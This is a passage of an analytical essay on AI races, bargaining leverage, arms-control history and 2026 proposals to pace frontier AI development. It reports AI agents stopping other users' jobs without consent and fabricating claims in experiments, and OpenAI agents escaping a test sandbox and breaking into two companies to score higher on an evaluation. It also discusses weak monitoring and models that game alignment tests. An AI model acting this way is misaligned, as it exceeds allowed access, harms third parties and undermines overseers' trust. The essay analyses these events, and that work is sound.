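These results support Dai's original argument that one agent avoids losses that separate agents incur when they deal with each other. But the teams' main problem with the computing budget was inaction rather than conflict. No agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most, and as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

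GPT and Qwen agents seized resources by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually produced more value for the group than runs of the same scenario without it. This fits the diagnosis that teams lacked someone to set priorities. It also complicates the case for agents respecting each other's claims, although the users whose jobs were stopped still had reason to object.

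The teams could get most of the benefit of a single agent while staying separate. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Two powerful AIs might also gain more from a shared rule and a referee like the one in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending than from a full merger. But the Claude agents accepted a lead the researchers had chosen, and rivals with incompatible goals would first have to agree on one.

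The argument about leverage concerns that agreement, which *Worse Together* doesn't test. The researchers set the value of each job, so the agents never bargained over whose goals should count for more. None could build up strength beforehand. They could make promises in messages, but they couldn't rewrite themselves or jointly build a successor that would keep those promises. Paliskara and colleagues also saw agents fabricate claims, which is one reason messages alone would be a poor basis for a merger.

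AI agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions each had to send a job to one of two sites without seeing the others' choices. Site A could complete six jobs and site B two. After learning that an earlier job had succeeded at A, each agent could respond by choosing A. When all nine did so, they completed six jobs and left B idle. If each had instead chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.3 jobs on average, and a single planner that knew the capacities could have completed eight.

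Two AIs with similar training might have the same trouble in a bargain. If their similarity led both to conclude that they should commit to demanding 60%, they would clash unless they could notice the problem and agree on something else.

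## Weapons programmes built as bargaining leverage

The students in these experiments played for a few dollars, but governments have tried something similar with battleships and nuclear missiles, building them partly to trade away in negotiations. It is hard to say exactly what governments gained from such weapons, because they usually want several things from arms control at once. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as aims.

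### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States and Japan continued the large naval programmes they had begun during the war, and Britain felt forced to keep up. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the countries stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years. They would scrap the ones under construction and limit their total tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The three governments accepted most of this in a 1922 treaty, which France and Italy also signed.

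Existing fleets would have given a different ratio. According to the encyclopedia article *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021), Japan's delegation at first put the strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5.

| Share of the three navies' total | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing strength, by Japan's count | 46% | 31% | 22% |
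| Treaty limits | 38% | 38% | 23% |

On these figures, the United States gained seven percentage points for ships it had not finished building. According to a U.S. Navy history, President Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line ships and taken the American fleet past the British one. Britain gave up its lead because it expected to come third if the race continued, so the ability to build counted for more than the ships already afloat.

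It is less clear that the Americans would have used that ability. Voters had turned against Wilson's plans, and Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, thinks Congress was very unlikely to fund the programme at close to its original level. If so, the United States gave up ships it would probably never have had. Hayes also doubts that Britain and Japan conceded much, because Britain mostly scrapped obsolete ships and Japan, in his view, accepted a limit well above its 1922 strength. His claim about Japan is hard to reconcile with the Japanese count, which put Japan at 70% of American strength and so made the 60% limit a real loss.

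Japan's navy wanted 70% because it calculated that it needed that much to win a war in the western Pacific, close to home. The US Navy's calculations were similar, which is why the Americans insisted on 60%. In return for accepting this, Japan got a ban on further fortification of the three countries' Pacific islands. The ban may have been worth more to Japan than the extra ten points, since American ships would have to fight far from well-defended bases. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), by an American critic, dismissed the quarrel over the ratio as a distraction that hid Japan's real objective.

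The limits held for over a decade. Dissenters in the Japanese navy began to challenge them in 1930, and the race in large warships resumed in the mid-1930s. While the limits held, the countries kept arming in other ways, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. The treaty had divided up power itself, much like the bargains Chadefaux describes, so a country that grew dissatisfied could reopen the terms by building more ships.

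### Trading away missile defence

Hayes uses "bargaining chip" to mean a weapon that a government develops, deploys or keeps so that it has something to offer in negotiations. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union, which began in November 1969, prompted much of the debate about such weapons, including the article *The bargaining chip and SALT* in *Political Science Quarterly* (Bresler and Gray, 1977).

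The clearest bargaining chip was Safeguard, an American system for shooting down incoming missiles. President Nixon announced it in March 1969, with plans for 12 sites. The Senate split evenly over it that August, and the vice president's vote saved it. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to trade it for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. A State Department paper warned in January 1970 that if Congress refused to expand Safeguard, the Soviets might have almost no incentive left to limit missile defences.

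In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each side limit its missile defences to its capital. Burr thinks they may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviets were interested at once, and American officials worried that the news would leak and turn Congress against Safeguard. When the Soviets suggested a separate agreement on missile defence, Kissinger turned it down because he wanted to keep his leverage over their offensive missiles.

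He did get limits on Soviet weapons in return. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defensive sites, and a protocol in 1974 cut this to one. Alongside the treaty, the Soviets accepted a five-year limit on offensive missile launchers. This stopped a rapid Soviet build-up, although it allowed them 1,607 launchers on land and 740 on submarines, compared with 1,054 and 656 for the United States.

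How much of this was due to Safeguard is uncertain. The American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) acknowledge that Congress would never have funded the full system. Hayes suspects the Soviets also gave up little, because by then they seemed more interested in testing new missiles than in deploying more old ones. The CIA had noticed in 1970 that the Soviets were scaling back Moscow's defences, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm them.

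The Soviet build-up may have mattered as much as the American one. South Asian Voices' *The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting on the U.S.-Soviet Strategic Relationship* attributes Moscow's decision to enter the talks to its 1960s build-up, which had ended its inferiority in missiles. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both governments also used arms control to protect their joint dominance of the international system. If so, they had a reason to settle that had little to do with either side's bargaining chips.

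### Keeping multiple warheads

The United States did not trade away its second new technology, multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. American engineers began testing MIRVs in August 1968, largely to get through missile defences. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were and give up both missile defences and MIRVs.

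*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how the White House prevented a ban on MIRVs. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep an American lead, but Congress was pressing for a ban, so in 1970 they offered one that they expected the Soviets to reject. It required inspections on Soviet soil and prohibited testing and deploying MIRVs, but not producing them. The Soviets, who had tested none, replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. Each side's proposal allowed the step that helped it most.

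The Americans finished their tests that summer. After that, a ban on testing would have left the United States with a working weapon and the Soviet Union without one, so the Soviets would no longer accept it. Checking compliance also became harder, because radar and satellites can observe a test, but someone has to inspect a deployed missile to count its warheads.

The American lead did not last long. In June 1972 a White House official said the United States had about 5,900 missile warheads and the Soviets about 3,700, and Kissinger told senators that the United States would stay ahead even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974, and were soon adding about 500 warheads a year to their land-based missiles. By April 1973 Kissinger was warning Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. A year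 later he was considering giving up a new bomber or a new submarine to get the Soviets to slow down. In November 1974 the two governments provisionally agreed to a limit of 1,320 MIRV launchers each.

The United States had therefore lost its lead without getting better terms from it, and both sides were less safe. A few MIRVed missiles could destroy many of the other side's missiles in their silos, which gave an advantage to whoever fired first. Kieninger considers this a missed opportunity, though he concedes that nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's proposal. Soviet negotiators didn't raise MIRVs in the first round of talks either.

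Nixon never really meant to trade MIRVs, so they are weak evidence about what a sincere offer would have achieved. But Hayes argues that weapons sincerely built as bargaining chips also tend not to be traded away. A rival will make concessions only for a weapon it expects to see deployed, so the government has to fund the weapon steadily and defend it in public. By the time anyone wants to trade it, officers, officials and contractors have careers that depend on it. Meanwhile, the rival develops bargaining chips of its own. Hayes preferred small, public, unilateral cuts that would put pressure on the other side to follow.

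### NATO's 1979 decision and the 1987 treaty

Advocates of bargaining chips have a better example in Europe. In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying SS-20 missiles, which could reach NATO countries in Europe but not the United States. NATO (1979) responded with the dual-track decision. It would deploy new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe from 1983 unless the Soviets had stopped deploying the SS-20 by then, and it offered talks in the meantime.

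*The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (Cooper, 2025) gives the American side. The United States planned to deploy almost 600 missiles. The Soviets first refused to talk, then began negotiations in 1981 while encouraging opposition to the missiles in Western Europe. They walked out when the first missiles arrived in November 1983, but agreed to return to the talks in January 1985, with deployment nearly complete. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 then banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles of short and intermediate range worldwide.

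Several American officials told Cooper that the treaty would not have happened without the deployments, but they had reason to credit their own policy, and Cooper acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to establish. The timing partly supports them, because the Soviets agreed to return to the talks two months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. But the treaty took nearly three more years, and Coe and Vaynman show that much of the progress came from working out how to verify it. The first round of talks had stalled over American demands for inspections anywhere at any time, which the Americans later decided they could not accept either. In the second round, they designed a sensor for one missile factory that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing details of the other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide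 waste and incompetence. NATO's deployments may have brought the Soviets back to the talks, but they don't explain how the two sides reached a treaty they could verify.

Even if the deployments were essential, NATO did not race the way an AI developer would if it built as fast as possible without offering to stop on any terms. NATO announced how many missiles it would deploy, waited four years before deploying them, and said what would make it stop. It also took a risk, because its missiles could hit command centres in Moscow with little warning, and in Powell's model an advantage to attacking first makes war more likely.

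START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, is a partial answer to Hayes. The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory*, an opinion piece from the Reagan years, doubted that the administration would ever give up its planned MX missile in a deal. The United States later cut back production of the MX, cancelled its rail-based version, and abandoned another mobile missile before deploying it. So governments do sometimes trade away their bargaining chips, although by then the Cold War was ending and the weapons had become less important.

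Cooper also describes how the two countries swapped positions on freezing their arsenals. In 1967 the United States had more nuclear weapons and proposed a freeze, which the Soviets refused because they were catching up. In the early 1980s the Soviets had more and favoured a freeze, but the Americans refused. A developer that races ahead and then proposes a pause at current levels should expect its rivals to refuse too.

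But restraint also has a poor record. Cooper points out that for more than a decade the United States mostly replaced old nuclear weapons with equal numbers of new ones, while Russia and China expanded their arsenals and showed little interest in negotiating. This suggests that rivals may not copy unilateral restraint, although China still had fewer weapons than the United States and so had little reason to see American restraint as a concession. Cooper proposes a modest remedy in which the United States would start by putting 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles and preparing for a larger build-up, while offering a treaty with equal limits.

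### Whether arms races lead to war

A stronger bargaining position is of little use if acquiring it starts a war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 military disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair separately. When Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different counting rules, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war.

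Neither figure measures the effect of arms races, because countries arm when they expect to fight, and the same hostility may produce both the race and the war. A sample of disputes also leaves out races that deterred a dispute or ended in a treaty. The largest race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them. But it is a single case, and if it had ended in nuclear war, there might be no researchers left to record it. The studies also leave out the main danger in models of AI races, which is that the technology itself goes wrong in peacetime.

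### When monitoring makes a country easier to attack

Arms control could save both sides a lot of money, yet it is rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors who check for cheating also learn things that would help their own government win a war. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a country could let in enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

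In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while the other watches. If we ignore the discounting of future payoffs, a deal without inspections works only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total amount the deal saves the two sides, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than with the punishment for being caught, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If secret work has a 10% chance of success per period, a 31% chance of detection is enough to deter it, but if the chance of success is 20%, the chance of detection has to be 84%. Monitoring therefore has to be closer to perfect when a country can develop the weapon faster.

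Inspections can raise τ, but they may also reveal where to strike. If this second effect is large, any level of monitoring that would reassure one side would endanger the other. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Satellites later made it possible to monitor missile silos without inspectors, which helped make SALT possible.

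Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman believe that the two sides could otherwise have made a deal and avoided the war, though this can't be tested.

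A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but software improvements are more like aircraft, because the same research serves civilian and military purposes. Inspecting a model could also help a rival copy or attack it. That risk would be greater in a merger, where each AI may have to reveal its code and goals before either is bound by the agreement. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, but both sides would have to trust it not to leak what it learns. The sensor used under the INF Treaty is a more encouraging precedent, because it limited what the inspectors themselves could learn.

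### Giving up a ship and giving up knowledge

The most successful of these deals covered objects that people could count and destroy. Knowledge is harder to give up. No treaty could erase what American engineers had learned from testing MIRVs, and Iraq kept the experts it would have needed to restart its programmes. Similarly, an AI developer could switch off its chips or hand them over, but it could not easily unlearn how to train a powerful system. Compute is therefore more useful in bargaining than capability, and a developer that turns its compute into capability as fast as possible uses up the part it could trade.

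A merger would not require either side to scrap what it had built, so the Washington ratio is a closer precedent than the INF Treaty, which left both sides with none of the banned missiles and gave neither a larger share. The Washington ratio is also the precedent in which potential strength improved the terms most. But all of these agreements were temporary. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, so a government that bargained badly could eventually try again.

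Arms control is also no guide to whether a developer would keep control of its leverage. Governments worried that their missiles might malfunction or that someone might launch them without permission, but the missiles had no goals and could not negotiate. An AI system built as a bargaining chip might make a deal for itself, as DeepCent-2 does in *AI 2027*.

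## What AI developers and governments did about pace in 2025 and 2026

AI developers say they are hurrying because of rival companies and countries, not because of future mergers between AI systems. Their conduct is therefore evidence about whether rivals match a build-up, and whether competition erodes safety work and speeds up deployment. It provides little evidence about racing for leverage in a merger, because a developer that expected its AI to bargain over the long-run future might behave differently.

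### The reasons developers give

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives two main reasons for staying at the frontier, one of which is that somebody worse might get there first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that refusing to build AI might put it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", although he also called building it too fast reckless. In an earlier essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States. He ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, since they control the data centres and the models and may be able to influence many millions of users.

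Amodei's other reason is influence over competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is workable and others copy it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He denies that "Race to the Top" means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he concedes that a company has more influence when it leads and that its lead also speeds up the whole field.

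This resembles the argument for leverage, since in both cases strength now is supposed to bring influence later. However, a rival gives up much less by copying a safety practice than by ceding part of the future, so a developer probably needs less of a lead to have this kind of influence. Amodei says that a developer that is behind can still have some of it. Anthropic took a harder line after the White House Accord, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled that better.

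OpenAI's reasons are similar. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reports a more fatalistic reason from Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen even without him. A developer who joins the race for this reason gives the others grounds to do the same.

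### Whether rivals matched each other

Anthropic has built up its resources. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety policy advocate. The list includes deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, where Claude now "leads" 26% of development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions and predated his call for a slower pace. The decisions can be both ordinary business and a buildup. In the arming models, a rival responds to what a party has built, whatever the reason for building it.

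None of the American companies has kept a long lead. Amodei wrote in November that they are "rarely more than a few months apart". We would expect this if each company matched the others' efforts, but also if they all bought similar chips and learned from the same research without paying much attention to each other.

The pace of releases is ambiguous in the same way. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI was describing work by its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026 and had released the GPT-5.6 series by the time its employees signed a letter about pace in late July. Rivalry may have hurried the newer release, but another explanation is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Amodei says this is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer. A company with no rivals could use AI in the same way, though it would have less reason to do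 so before it understood the risks.

Many of the people developing AI blame competition for its pace. According to Willison (2026), the signatories of the July letter were concerned about intense competitive pressure combined with the automation of AI research. They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who are both directly involved in that competition. Their testimony is better evidence that developers are matching each other than the release dates are, although people who want a common rule also have a reason to emphasise the pressure they are under.

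### Whether safety margins shrank

The clearest loosening was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. According to Calvin, version 3 dropped a unilateral commitment to slow or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic supplemented the policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that places no binding requirements on models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

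That defence doesn't mention rivals, but an unconditional promise to stop puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when nobody else has made one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier to sustain when each firm's restraint depends on the other's, which suggests why a company might drop an unconditional promise. But a conditional promise is useful only if the firms can check each other's compliance.

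Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company also changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The change alone doesn't show whether the old thresholds were wrong or just inconvenient. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists what became worse. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for the best tests to measure. It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

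The testing organisation METR reviewed the misalignment rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the unpublished version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

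This matters a great deal for premise 4, that the system holding the power will be aligned. If a model is safe mostly because it is too weak to do much harm, each gain in capability reduces the safety margin, and only better alignment or safeguards can restore it. METR's review was fairly light. It was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

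METR had far more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By late November, Anthropic said that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, the warning came some months late, which is a long delay in a market where leads last a few months.

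Rivalry also restricted what the public could learn. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it could speed up other developers. That worry is fair, but the redactions mean outsiders have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

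Even full access might not be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on them. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests without learning whether the results are good evidence of alignment.

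### Testing, releases and delays

In the most serious incident of 2026, which OpenAI revealed on 21 July, the company's AI agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Amodei thinks that a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He adds that similar but milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

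The agents escaped because OpenAI didn't run its test securely enough, and Anthropic's classifier gap also looks like an oversight. Either company might have been more careful with more time. But neither case proves that competition shortens testing, because neither shows a developer cutting a test short when a rival was about to release something.

There are several cases of developers slowing down. Both companies reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, in order to improve safety. Amodei cites the delay of an earlier model, Mythos, as another sacrifice. Then, on 30 November, he announced a longer list, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, sets out:

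- Anthropic will start the first stage of training for its next generation of models in January instead of November, or later if its work on security and alignment isn't ready.
- It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.
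- More than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who moved earlier.

No incident prompted the training delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. As roughly estimated with Gan's race model, arriving six weeks late lowers a lab's chance of beating two evenly matched rivals from 33% to 31%, and arriving two weeks late lowers it by less than one percentage point. These figures overstate the effect of the 14-day wait, since researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

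Investors weren't alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), although other news may have contributed. It is unclear how much delay a company would accept alone. In the same calculation, four 90-day delays with no response from rivals would lower the lab's chance to 17%.

### Proposals for a common pace

In June, Anthropic said in a report that a global slowdown would "likely be a good thing" (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development*, 2026). It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. On 28 July, AI company employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The next day, Nolan's *More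 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported the number of signatures, which reached 1,324 within the week.

The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow down, which they say don't exist. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they are not yet asking anyone to do so. This made the letter easier to sign, since an employee could support it while believing that a slowdown now would be a mistake.

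Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do for their regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about how alignment fails by studying today's models, unlike those of 2023.

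The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September, recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, but auditors might help companies notice sooner when a rival speeds up.

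In November, Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, which could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the government might also be able to block training or releases. Amodei still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

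OpenAI proposed a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. Altman and Brockman want to restrict how far superintelligence may exceed people, with companies proving their safeguards before they build anything smarter. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

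exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means a better predictor.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an offer to collaborate. He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most damaging for a pacing agreement, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep advancing by putting its compute into reinforcement learning. Any single measure also favours whichever company is strongest at what it leaves out, so rivals could bargain over the choice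 of measure before they had agreed to slow down.

The AI Futures Project's plan is the most ambitious of these. Axios reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, with several companies in several countries growing slowly in view of one another. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about everything except model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Such openness slows the race in Gan's model, but Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up its competitors. Both could be right, since openness might slow the race if everyone practises it, while a company that opens up alone helps its rivals.

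### Capture, antitrust and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), whose politics are quite different from Sacks's, makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that an unregulated race for market share is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when it asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

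Both superpowers favoured nuclear freezes when they were ahead, which gives this objection some force. But the speed limit is an odd way for a company to protect a lead. If the law follows Anthropic's version, the wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leader while followers caught up. The charge of regulatory capture fits audits and risk assessments better, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one.

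A private agreement on pace may break antitrust law, even if its purpose is safety, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they develop or sell. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Yet in September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. A law that set the pace for everyone would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Congress changes hands in January, and Parekh expects the argument over who writes the rules to run through 2027.

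The most common objection to a pause is that China would take the lead. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both stopped, the next closest country might need a couple of years to catch up.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that an American slowdown would slow China as well. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (train their own models on the outputs), and less advanced models and algorithms to steal. The US would therefore lose less of its lead in a short pause than it might seem, although in Gan's model of two countries this effect fades as the gap closes.

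Amodei would pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls on advanced chips. He has welcomed an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China. The controls may protect the American lead during a pause, but they give China a reason to refuse one, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. An offer to ease the controls in return for inspection would be more attractive to China but would use up some of America's leverage.

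### What inspectors would have to check

Scher and colleagues give the fullest account of how to verify a slowdown. Their proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

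| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Does it exist now? |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing AI chips are | Sales records, compulsory reporting, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers, surprise inspections | The methods do, but not an international system that uses them |
| Where new chips go | Tracking from the few factories that make them | Feasible while so few companies make advanced chips |
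| What the chips are doing | Inspectors with continuing physical access to data centres | Possible but intrusive |
| Whether a chip is training a model or only running one | Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chip | Still to be developed |
| Whether researchers are improving algorithms | Legal bans, whistleblowers, evaluators inside companies | Anthropic has begun admitting evaluators |

The workload check is hard because reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on having the model produce answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Even inspectors on site would need to know what the software was for. On-chip mechanisms would reduce the number of inspections and allow more legitimate use, but a deal made soon would have to begin with inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that on-site inspection risks leaking sensitive information, a problem that has also limited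 arms control.

Embedded evaluators can see whether a company follows its own rules at the sites it shows them, but they cannot find a data centre that the company or its government has never mentioned.

### What hidden compute would do to a deal

The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside monitored sites. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. It assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed in a common number format, and it uses the chip prices that Scher and colleagues assume.

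| Hidden chips | Cost | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to match DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 18 days | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 12 days |

A cluster of 16 chips is nearly harmless under these rules. A cluster of 1,000 could break the ban within a month while drawing little more than a megawatt, which an ordinary factory could disguise. Ten thousand chips would be harder to conceal, but a government could easily afford them.

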